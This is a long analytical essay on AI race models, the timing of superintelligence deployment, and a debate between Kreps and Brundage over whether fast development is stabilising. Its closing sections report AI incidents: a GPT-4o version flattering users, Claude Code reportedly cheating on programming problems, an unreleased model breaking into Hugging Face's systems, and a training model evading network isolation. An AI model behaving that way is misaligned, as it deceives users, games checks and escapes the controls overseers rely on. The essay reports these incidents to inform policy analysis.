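Each state may also believe that it is the more careful one. If a state thinks its own AGI would be 80 percent safe and its rival's only 70 percent, leading becomes better by 172 instead of 72 when D is 1,000, and by 1,072 when D is 10,000. Greater fear of disaster now makes the state more eager to race. Tan thinks the heads of several AI companies reason this way, since they justify their own haste by pointing to the carelessness of others. Both sides in a two-way race can act on the belief that they are the safer one, even though at most one of them can be right.

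*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two states each choose whether to race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, or to pause and make it completely safe. A state that wins by racing runs a 15 percent risk of disaster. Racing against a rival that has paused improves a state's chance of winning. The model also includes the size of the winner's advantage, the gap between the two states and the uncertainty about whether a lead will bring victory.

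Their formulas give these results for two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty. The harm from a disaster is given as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

| Cost of disaster | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| Between 1.6 and 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to |
| Above 8.9 | Each pauses even if the other races |

If losing is less damaging, so that the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the two thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about who would win also lowers them.

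A large gap between the states can cause a different problem. Suppose the leader would win 95 percent of the time if both paused, and a disaster is twice as bad as winning is good. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the laggard accepts the risk of racing because it can raise its chance of winning from 5 to 19 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this situation subversion. It resembles the case of the frustrated laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

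### Why the two models disagree

Tan compares leading only with following, and assumes that someone will deploy AGI. Waiting does not lower the follower's risk, because the rival goes ahead and is no more careful. In the other model, both states can pause, and a pause makes the technology safer, so how bad a disaster would be affects whether they pause.

Tan's example omits the case where neither state deploys AGI, which we can add with a payoff of 0 for both. With D at 1,000, a state then gets 0 if both hold back, −128 if it races alone and −200 if it holds back alone. If both race, each has an even chance of leading and so expects −164. This is the assurance game again. A state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 22 percent likely to do so, and with D at 10,000 the threshold falls to 2 percent. A larger disaster therefore does deter states if they have some hope of stopping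 together.

Tan argues that similar models describe the time before a race, when states can still choose whether to cooperate, and that once the race is under way, a state has to accept its rival's acceleration as a fact. This may be true in the last weeks, if a rival is about to deploy and no one can stop it. It is much less plausible years earlier, and Tan accepts that a leader could put safety first if it knew its rival was far from ready.

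The more hopeful model also assumes, generously, that a pause is completely safe and has no downside, and that one of the states still wins the prize afterwards. Such a pause is closer to a slow, careful race than to a permanent ban. A government would have less reason to agree if it thought that a pause would only delay the same danger, or that it would lose the prize for good. The result also depends on the 15 percent risk from racing. If that risk were 5 percent, a disaster would have to be 2.9 times as bad as winning is good, rather than 1.6 times, before either state would join a pause.

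Roussel and colleagues think that states are coming to see a disaster as more harmful. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. This is evidence of concern, but not of how governments would weigh a disaster against losing to a rival. Roussel and colleagues accept that there is little room for a moratorium at present.

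Other recent models fall between these two. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. Each chooses a normal pace or a faster one that neglects safety. Cooperation still becomes more stable when the perceived harm from rushing outweighs the advantage of being first. So the harm a disaster would do can affect the countries' choices even if someone is bound to build AGI, as long as going slower makes it safer. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding to the model dangers that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

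In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Their result is closer to Tan's. The companies race once the market is large enough, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Splitting the same resources among more companies shifts effort from safety to speed, which makes a disaster more likely.

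### The Manhattan Trap

These models take the payoffs as given. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) ask what someone who wants to race must believe about those payoffs. The usual case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that the first state to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that these make the race self-defeating.

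Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would put rivals at the winner's mercy, those rivals have a strong reason to steal it or attack the project before it is finished. If it could defeat every army in the world, losing control of it would threaten the state that built it as much as anyone else. And if its controllers could dominate foreign powers, they could also dominate their own country, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect. Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed states would prefer joint restraint to racing, which makes this an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

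The first step depends on whether rivals would risk war with a nuclear power, which is a large, separate question. The argument about theft is simpler and harder to refute. Leaks from a project help the rival keep up, and the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.

The second step is convincing about how bad a loss of control would be, but less convincing about how likely it is. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would probably require a very rapid jump in ability, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual one, and that a rapid jump leaves little time to develop methods of control. This suggests the risk is higher than it would be with slower progress. They take no position on how high it is, yet later describe it as high. Someone who thinks control will be easy can accept the whole comparison and still want to race.

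The third step may not deter the people who make the decision, because leaders who expect to hold concentrated power may see it as a benefit even though it endangers citizens. A government that already rules without checks has even less to lose. The step therefore works better as an argument to American voters than as a prediction of how states will behave.

Even if all three steps hold, the states still need to trust each other, and the paper gives two very different impressions of how much. In its illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, although the printed table swaps these last two numbers. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. This fits the paper's claim that an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far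 from perfect.

But the paper also describes a United States that is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It sees a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead if the United States stops, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would stop only if it were at least 90 percent sure that China would not go ahead. If the risks of war and of losing democracy raised the danger of its own project to 30 percent, it would still have to be at least 70 percent sure.

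The Manhattan Trap is a strong reply to people who say that superintelligence would be all-powerful but also treat racing for it as safe. It is a weaker reply to those who expect AI to bring a large but limited advantage. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish trying to keep a general technological lead from racing to superintelligence.

### What people do in race games

Models assume that players calculate well. To see what people actually do, some researchers use war games, in which participants act out a crisis. Katzke and Futerman cite games run by Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) in which players who fell behind in a race to radically transformative AI regularly ended up in direct military conflict. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants discussed an AI-related national security crisis with someone playing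 the American national security adviser. Such games can reveal options and fears that a model omits, but they cannot show how likely an outcome is, because the organisers write the scenario and the players know that no lives are at stake.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in every round, whatever the other player chose. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, and players who tied shared it.

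The winner could suffer a setback and lose all the money from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. For example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60 percent maximum had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Even at 90 percent, people often chose Unsafe. In later, exploratory analyses, the best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous choice. When the two were level and the player had just chosen Safe, the odds that the player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.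 Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

This supports the idea that recklessness spreads from one competitor to the other, although the design cannot prove that one choice caused the next. The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. After rounds in which both had chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe than players who were ahead. This difference was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The rules may also explain part of the difference, because only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. A player who expected to keep losing could therefore choose Unsafe at no risk.

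The players also played alone for small sums, whereas a government has advisers, spies and years to decide. Every pair competed under the same rules, so the experiment cannot show how much more safely people would have played without a rival. Each player's recklessness endangered only that player's own winnings, which leaves out the shared disaster that Tan and Roussel and colleagues disagree about. A test of their disagreement would let one player's mistake wipe out both players' money and give the pair a chance to stop together.

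## Does an unstable world give a reason to develop the technology sooner?

In most race models, two states are safe if both hold back. But if the world is already dangerous, waiting is risky even when no rival is racing. A government might reason that every year of instability carries some chance of catastrophe, and that it should build the technology soon because a powerful enough version would remove that chance. The strength of this argument depends on how large the yearly danger is and how much safer the technology would become during the delay.

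### State risk and transition risk

The argument rests on a distinction between state risk and step risk, which seems to have originated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State risk is danger that grows with the time spent in a vulnerable condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A state risk of 0.1 percent a year adds up to about 10 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years.

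Transition risk is the danger faced once, when moving from one condition to another. Delaying the move does not increase this risk, and may reduce it if people use the time to prepare. The usual example is the creation of the first superintelligence, which might escape human control.

The same technology can bring both a transition risk and a state risk. Some of the Manhattan Project's physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, which would have been a transition risk. The nuclear arsenals that followed have been a state risk ever since.

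### The best time to take a one-off risk

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites a minimal model by Binder (2021) that weighs the risk of waiting against the risk of deploying. In the model, humanity faces a constant background risk, L, of being destroyed in any given year. It can deploy a superintelligence at any time, and all the danger ends if this works safely, but humanity is lost if it does not. The chance that deployment goes wrong, p, falls as safety research progresses.

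Humanity succeeds if it survives until time t and the technology is then safe:

chance of success = e^(−Lt) × (1 − p)

Waiting a little longer shrinks the first factor at the rate L, but it raises the second factor, the chance of a safe deployment, because p is falling. The best moment to deploy is when the proportional growth rate of that chance has fallen to L, because until then the benefit of waiting outweighs the loss.

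Suppose that p falls at a constant rate k. The chance of a safe deployment, 1 − p, then grows by kp a year, which is kp/(1 − p) in proportion to its size. Setting this equal to L gives the risk worth accepting:

p = L/(L + k)

With k = 0.1, the transition risk falls by about a tenth each year. If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, humanity should wait until the transition risk is down to about 1 percent. If the background risk is 1 percent a year, it should go ahead when the transition risk is about 9 percent. If the transition risk starts at 20 percent, the wait is about 30 years in the first case and about 8 in the second.

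| Years of waiting | Transition risk by then | Chance of success if L is 0.1% | Chance of success if L is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 9% | 90% | 84% |
| 14 | 5% | 94% | 83% |
| 30 | 1% | 96% | 73% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 90% | 37% |

The table also shows how much misjudging the background risk lowers the chance of success. If people believe the risk is 1 percent when it is really 0.1 percent, they deploy after 8 years instead of 30, and their chance of success falls from 96 to 90 percent. The opposite mistake is worse. If they believe the risk is 0.1 percent when it is really 1 percent, they wait 30 years instead of 8, and their chance falls from 84 to 73 percent, which is lower than if they had deployed immediately.

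Someone who thinks both values of L equally likely should wait about 14 years. This compromise comes within about two percentage points of the best result for either value. Deploying immediately would be right only if the background risk were at least 2.5 percent a year.

### How large is the yearly risk?

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) adds up the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the chance that various dangers will permanently destroy humanity's future. Nuclear war, climate change, natural disasters and similar state risks come to 0.003 percent a year. By the paper's guess, a year of safety research would lower the risk from superintelligence by one percentage point, about 300 times the yearly state risk. It concludes that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much state risk.

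The estimate rises sharply if it includes other new technologies, especially engineered diseases. Ord's figures for these technologies add up to about 8 percent over a century. An aligned superintelligence, meaning one that reliably does what people intend, might help humanity survive them, so the paper calls this the strongest argument for building it sooner. But doing so would leave less time for safety research. The paper argues that it would be better to slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a policy known as differential technological development.

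Forecasters disagree too. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports a tournament in which one group put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 percent and another at 6 percent. These totals include extinction caused by AI, so they overstate the background risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses 0.1 percent a year as an illustration. The table below applies Binder's formula to each figure, again with k = 0.1 and a starting risk of 20 percent.

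| Estimate | Yearly risk | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters | 0.003% | 65 years |
| Extinction, lower forecast | 0.013% | 50 years |
| Extinction, higher forecast | 0.08% | 32 years |
| Ord's figures including other new technologies | 0.09% | 31 years |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration | 0.1% | 30 years |

The highest estimate is more than 30 times the lowest, but the waits are all decades long and differ only by a factor of about two.

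Strategic instability has little effect on these figures, because most nuclear wars would not destroy humanity for good. Ord puts the chance that a nuclear war will do so at about 1 in 1,000 per century. If the spread of nuclear weapons made this ten times as likely, the figure in the first row would rise only to about 0.012 percent a year.

The result changes if any nuclear war counts as a catastrophe, since a yearly chance of 1 percent would not be absurd. But the formula treats every catastrophe as equally bad. If a nuclear war would be a tenth as bad as losing humanity's whole future, a 1 percent chance of one should count as roughly 0.1 percent, which brings the best wait back to about 30 years.

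### Why a threatened government accepts more risk

Governments usually care more about their own country than about humanity as a whole. Suppose a government sees a 2 percent chance each year of being conquered or destroyed, and believes that superintelligence would end this danger. By the same formula, it should accept a transition risk of 17 percent and deploy after less than two years. If the background risk to humanity is only 0.1 percent a year, deploying that early cuts humanity's chance of success from 96 percent to 83 percent.

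The government's decision makes sense given its own interests. Being conquered would be a total loss for the government, but most of humanity would survive. A failed superintelligence would harm everyone, including people in countries that had faced no threat and had no say in the decision. The government gets most of the benefit of acting early and bears only part of the risk.

If one side deploys the technology, it may frighten its rival, which then faces a higher yearly risk and has a reason to develop the technology sooner to escape it. This incentive exists even if neither side wants to dominate the other, and competition between developers adds to it.

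### Growth and the "time of perils"

Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider technology in general rather than a single invention. They start from the idea, popularized by the astronomer Carl Sagan, that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which it can destroy itself but has not yet learned to make itself safe. In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level, including the dangerous ones.

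Suppose the dangerous period would last 50 years, with a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe each year. Humanity would have a 78 percent chance of surviving it. If progress were twice as fast, the period would last 25 years and the chance would be 88 percent. Faster progress may raise the risk next year, because more dangerous technology arrives sooner, but it still lowers the total risk over the period. If the risk never falls towards zero at any level of technology, a catastrophe is eventually certain however fast progress is. Stopping progress for good also makes a catastrophe certain, because the yearly risk then never goes away.

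The simple model gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a government that can give up some consumption to reduce risk. In a poor society, extra consumption is very valuable, so the government accepts dangerous technologies. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the government spends more on safety. Risk rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the value of extra consumption falls fast enough as people get richer.

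The benefit of speed can be small. In the paper's main example, the yearly risk is 0.1 percent today and humanity has a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. An extra 1.1 percent risk of catastrophe from the jump would cancel the gain.

The result applies most clearly to state risk. With transition risk, where the danger comes from making discoveries, faster progress may just bring the same dangers forward. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider the possibility that simultaneous experiments are more dangerous than sequential ones. If doubling the speed of progress quadruples the yearly transition risk, the total risk doubles even though the period is half as long. A safety policy that responds to the danger can offset some of this, but they call the overall effect ambiguous.

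In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. They also say that this rate can be finite when faster growth raises transition risk. It stays above zero as long as there is any state risk, but it could still be lower than today's rate. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes the passage about a finite rate but goes too far in taking the paper to mean that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun."

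### Objections to the growth argument

The theorem about speed assumes that all technologies advance together, so it does not cover a weapons programme or a race to superintelligence, each of which speeds up one technology. Speeding up only dangerous viruses, for example, is very different from speeding up vaccines and viruses equally.

The answer also depends on whether safety policy keeps pace with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protection improves with time, however fast technology advances. In that case, faster progress can make catastrophe certain where survival was otherwise possible. Laws and treaties often take years to negotiate, so this example may be closer to an arms race than the version in which governments respond perfectly.

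The philosopher David Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the work, written by Aschenbrenner alone. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he thought it wrongly tied risk to consumption, when the worst dangers plausibly come from new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model, in which risk depends directly on technology, withstands this criticism.

Another objection, which readers of the first draft associated with the researcher Carl Shulman, is more relevant to strategic instability. According to a comment in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, fear of being conquered can lead states to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they are. In 1950 the United States was the richest country in the world, and it responded to the Soviet atomic bomb by building a hydrogen bomb. The later model still has a single government that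 weighs consumption against safety, so it leaves out the rivals that make an unstable world dangerous.

Not all of the economic literature supports moving faster, either. In one scenario of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), growth driven by AI raises the yearly risk of extinction. If people are fairly averse to risk, a planner then accepts very little extinction risk, however much faster the economy would grow. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the same kind of preference leads a rich society to spend heavily on safety. Whether people who value survival highly favour faster growth might therefore depend on whether it makes them safer.

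A comment on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raises the possibility that the worst danger still lies ahead. If risk is low today but would be very high at its peak, it might be better not to advance toward that peak. Trammell and Aschenbrenner can reply that stagnation is eventually fatal, but that may take a long time. In the discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, one participant supposed a current risk of 1 percent per century. At that rate, humanity could stagnate for about 2,900 years before the accumulated risk reached 25 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it would take about 290 years.

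### Bostrom: the lives of people alive today

Bostrom makes the strongest recent case for accepting a large risk in the transition to superintelligence, and it depends very little on war. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom argues that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, and that developing it is therefore like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. He considers only people who are already alive.

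The simplest calculation assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, if they survive its launch, their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which raises their life expectancy to 1,400 years. Compared with never building it, launching immediately increases expected lifespan as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

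Bostrom then allows for a delay during which safety improves. His formula is close to Binder's, but the yearly danger is now an individual's chance of dying from any cause, which is 2.5 percent when life expectancy is 40 years. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls at the same rate as before, the best wait is about three and a half months. Binder's formula gave 30 years for a background risk of 0.1 percent. Most of the difference between the two results therefore comes from an ethical choice between protecting the lives of existing people and protecting the survival of humanity.

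Strategic instability has only a small effect on Bostrom's result. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait is about 9.5 years. Adding a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a war that kills everyone would shorten it by about four months. The argument would therefore be nearly as strong in a perfectly stable world. It depends on the technology curing people, so it would not justify rushing a weapon with no medical use.

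Bostrom suggests moving quickly until a system is ready to deploy and then pausing for a few months or years, because researchers will probably learn most about safety once they can study such a system. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The length of the pause should depend on safety tests. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could drive work underground or intensify competition between states, and says that his paper does not by itself support any particular policy.

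The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the calculation leaves out how much many people care about future generations. These people would not accept a serious risk of extinction in return for a very long life, he argues. Häggström also thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a subject Bostrom does not discuss.

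A footnote in Bostrom's paper allows the risk of doom to be read as the share of humanity expected to die. On that reading, killing just under 97 percent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would count as a gain under the simple model. Most people would find this monstrous, even though the average lifespan would rise. Later versions of Bostrom's model place less value on extra years in an already long life, which makes the calculation more cautious but does not address the unfairness.

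Replying to critics in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that concern for existing people may be only one part of a more complex ethics, and that it is worth studying one part at a time. Bostrom also says that voters and governments already give little weight to people who might live in future millennia. This is true, but it does not show that they are right to do so. The paper's calculation is best understood as measuring one real downside of delay.

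### Waiting helps only if safety improves

All these results depend on k, the rate at which the transition risk falls. The table gives Binder's best wait for three values of k when that risk starts at 20 percent.

| Rate at which transition risk falls (k) | Best wait if L is 0.1% | Best wait if L is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 79 years | None |
| 0.1 | 30 years | 8 years |
| 0.5 | 9 years | 5 years |

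When the background risk is 1 percent, the best wait is shorter if safety research progresses very slowly or very quickly than if it progresses at a moderate rate. People gain little by waiting for research that hardly works, and they soon have what they need if it works very well.

The best wait also depends on the starting risk. Tan assumes that deploying AGI without any safety research would almost certainly end in failure. If the starting risk is 100 percent and k is 0.1, the best wait is 24 years when the background risk is 1 percent and 46 years when it is 0.1 percent.

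Nobody has measured k, the productivity of safety research. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can promise without knowing it. In Gan's scenario, AI would take 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts at virtually everything, with a 75 percent chance that humans lose control along the way. The regulator wants to keep the risk near 1 percent a month, and to delay development by no more than a year so that a rival does not catch up. The regulator can do both only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan's central estimate.

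Under Gan's main policy, the lab first devotes all its computing power to safety, then follows its original development schedule several months late. Because computing power quadruples every year, a lab that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers, instead of half, to keep to the schedule, and can use many of the others for more safety research. If safety research is about a fifth more productive than the minimum, the policy keeps both promises and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

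Gan also distinguishes slowing down from using the extra time well. The state risk in this case comes from AI that is already running and might act against its developers. Developing the same systems more slowly prolongs exposure to that risk, and the transition risk stays the same unless safety research improves. A government that slows its AI companies but funds no safety work could therefore make things worse.

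### Does the technology end the danger?

Binder's model assumes that a safe superintelligence removes all other risks. If it removes only some of them, only those risks give a reason to hurry, because people will face the rest whenever they deploy. With a background risk of 1 percent a year, the best wait is 8 years if the technology would remove all of that risk, 14 years if it would remove half, and 30 years if it would remove a tenth.

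Earlier weapons did not end the dangers that led governments to build them. The hydrogen bomb was meant to protect the United States from a Soviet one, and within a few years both countries had them. If a technology adds a new state risk, that should count against hurrying to develop it. Superintelligence might be different, since it could in principle help prevent wars and stop epidemics. But a superintelligence that served one government might remove the danger to that government while increasing it for everyone else.

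### Is the danger the same every year?

The model also assumes that the background risk never changes. This matters because a faster programme reduces exposure only in the years it saves. A crash programme that would finish in eight years instead of ten does not reduce the danger during those eight years, so a crisis that is likely to be over in five is not a reason to start it.

Whether finishing early helps depends on the risk in years nine and ten. In Binder's model, after allowing for the lost safety research, finishing early raises the chance of success by 0.2 percentage points if that risk is 1 percent a year, but lowers it by 1.4 points if the risk is 0.1 percent a year. Leaders tend to start crash programmes in response to a present alarm, such as the Soviet atomic test of 1949, but to judge whether finishing early would help, they would need to forecast the danger years later.

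Danger may also rise as the technology gets closer. Bostrom thinks systems just short of AGI could spread the means to make biological weapons, or raise the stakes between states enough to cause a major war. That would be a reason to keep a pause at that stage short, but it could equally be a reason to stop earlier, before such systems exist, if the world were reasonably safe then and states could agree to stop.

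### Racing can create the danger it is meant to escape

The weakest assumption is that developing the technology faster leaves the background risk unchanged. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race would make war more likely. Military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a state that was falling behind might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. States would also fear a sudden shift in the balance of power. Even if AI could not disarm a nuclear rival, leaders who feared that it could might be quicker to attack.

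Suppose a race raises the background risk from 0.1 percent a year to 1 percent. The best wait then falls from 30 years to 8, and humanity's chance of success falls from 96 percent to 84 percent. An adviser who measured the danger during the race would correctly report that 30 years was too long to wait. That advice would be sound for a government that could not stop the race, but the race itself would have created the danger that justified the advice.

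Racing can also raise the transition risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* notes that worse relations between states make cooperation harder and could encourage reckless development. If the race also halved the rate at which safety improved, the best length of time to wait would fall to less than four years, and the chance of success would fall to 80 percent.

In these examples, choosing the best time to deploy cannot make up for a more dangerous world. At a background risk of 1 percent, waiting the ideal 8 years instead of deploying immediately raises the chance of success by 4 percentage points. Lowering the background risk to 0.1 percent, and then waiting longer, raises the chance of success by another 12 points.

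## Would faster AI development reduce miscalculation between rivals?

The calculations so far take the yearly danger as given, or assume that racing makes it worse. But part of the danger may come from rivals not knowing who is ahead, and faster progress might end that uncertainty sooner. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes arguments on both sides. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that a fast and visible race to AGI could make the world more stable, while Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed is itself the danger.

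### Kreps: the danger of not knowing

Kreps starts from the security dilemma, in which states that are unsure about a rival assume the worst. She thinks this uncertainty causes more miscalculation than the power of any weapon does, and cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. AI makes the problem harder because nobody can count it the way they count missiles. Progress depends on private code, data and computing clusters, and the leading companies may follow timetables their governments did not choose.

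In her view, the most dangerous time is therefore the period before AGI, when everyone expects it but nobody knows how close anyone else is. The longer this lasts, the more chances there are to misjudge a rival. Fast development that rivals could watch would shorten the period and give them similar expectations.

AGI could then help leaders foresee how a crisis might unfold. For example, it might estimate the economic damage from sanctions or the chance that a conflict between smaller allies would draw in the great powers. Kreps imagines governments and companies building their own systems and agreeing on common methods for testing them, rather than a single system run by the United Nations. If rivals' systems gave similar forecasts of where a military move would lead, the rivals would be less likely to misread each other.

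Kreps makes two important assumptions. The first is moderate transparency, meaning that governments and competing companies can see test results, the scale of computing power and other signs of progress, but not designs or training data. The second is that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which from 2025 means between 2040 and 2055.

Her historical evidence is mixed. Better information prevents a war only if it is reassuring. Cuba is a doubtful example because Khrushchev sent his missiles there after the United States had made its lead public, so a real imbalance that both sides knew about was part of the cause. If Jervis is right about the 1950s, ignorance may even have helped keep the peace.

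The forecasting benefit is also uncertain. In the same volume, James Fearon argues that no AI could predict whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028, because the answer depends on too many small events. Kreps's argument needs only rough probabilities, so this does not refute it. Bluffing is a more serious problem. Khrushchev lied about his missile factories, and a forecasting system would have to detect similar lies. A government that could predict how far a rival would retreat might also push it that far. Kreps herself warns that AGI could compound mistaken assumptions if leaders treated its output as neutral truth, and rivals with similar systems might all make the same mistake.

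### Brundage: speed leads to cut corners

Brundage argues that developers do not yet know how to understand or control their systems reliably, and that learning to do so takes time. A company that takes this time may fall behind its rivals. In 2025 companies gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held a model back for many months. Better testing methods seem unlikely to explain the change, because companies using them should have fixed more faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and users reported that Anthropic's Claude Code cheated on programming problems.

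Brundage also thinks fast-moving AI would create new ways to miscalculate. Automated forces on two sides might react to each other so quickly that a war began before anyone could intervene. Leaders in past crises usually had some time to talk, but a hotline would do little good in a war that started within seconds.

His most striking evidence is that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did. OpenAI's *Updating our preparedness framework*, from April 2025, permits this if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, so a rival's carelessness alone is not enough.

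OpenAI was still using that framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* rated a new model as the first to reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability. The clause may not last, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. The Anthropic and DeepMind policies that Brundage cites date from May and February 2025, so that part of his evidence is more than a year and a half old.

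Events in 2026 partly supported him. In July an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not been monitoring all the training runs in which models could use tools. The company then tightened its controls, but on 20 September a model in training used a configuration fault to get around its network isolation and reach the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety.

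The companies also slowed down, which corner-cutting alone would not explain. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer and kept its largest planned run on hold. After the September failure, it stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. Its new monitoring system uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the training of new models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

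However, OpenAI's pauses were short and came only after things had gone wrong. The company now wants common limits for all developers. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) says that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason. Competition made caution harder for OpenAI, as Brundage said it would, but did not prevent it.

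### Speed and openness are separate choices

Kreps compares fast development that is visible to rivals with slow development that is secret. Development could also be fast and secret, or slow and visible. Suppose, for illustration, that each year before AGI carries a 3 percent chance of a disastrous miscalculation if development is secret and a 1 percent chance if it is visible. The table gives the total chance before AGI arrives, assuming the fast pace halves the wait.

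| | AGI in 20 years, or 10 if fast | AGI in 2 years, or 1 if fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast and visible** | 10% | 1% |
| **Slow and visible** | 18% | 2% |
| **Fast and secret** | 26% | 3% |
| **Slow and secret** | 46% | 6% |

In this table, fast and visible development is the safest and slow and secret development is the most dangerous, as Kreps says. But openness reduces the risk more than speed does. With the longer wait, making slow, secret development visible lowers the risk from 46 to 18 percent, while speeding it up but keeping it secret lowers the risk only to 26 percent.

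The table leaves out the accidents that worry Brundage. Suppose slow development carries a 5 percent chance of an AI disaster. If AGI is 20 years away and rivals can watch each other, speeding up is still worthwhile unless it raises that chance above 14 percent. If AGI is two years away, raising it to 6 percent cancels the gain, because speeding up can shorten the period of uncertainty by so little.

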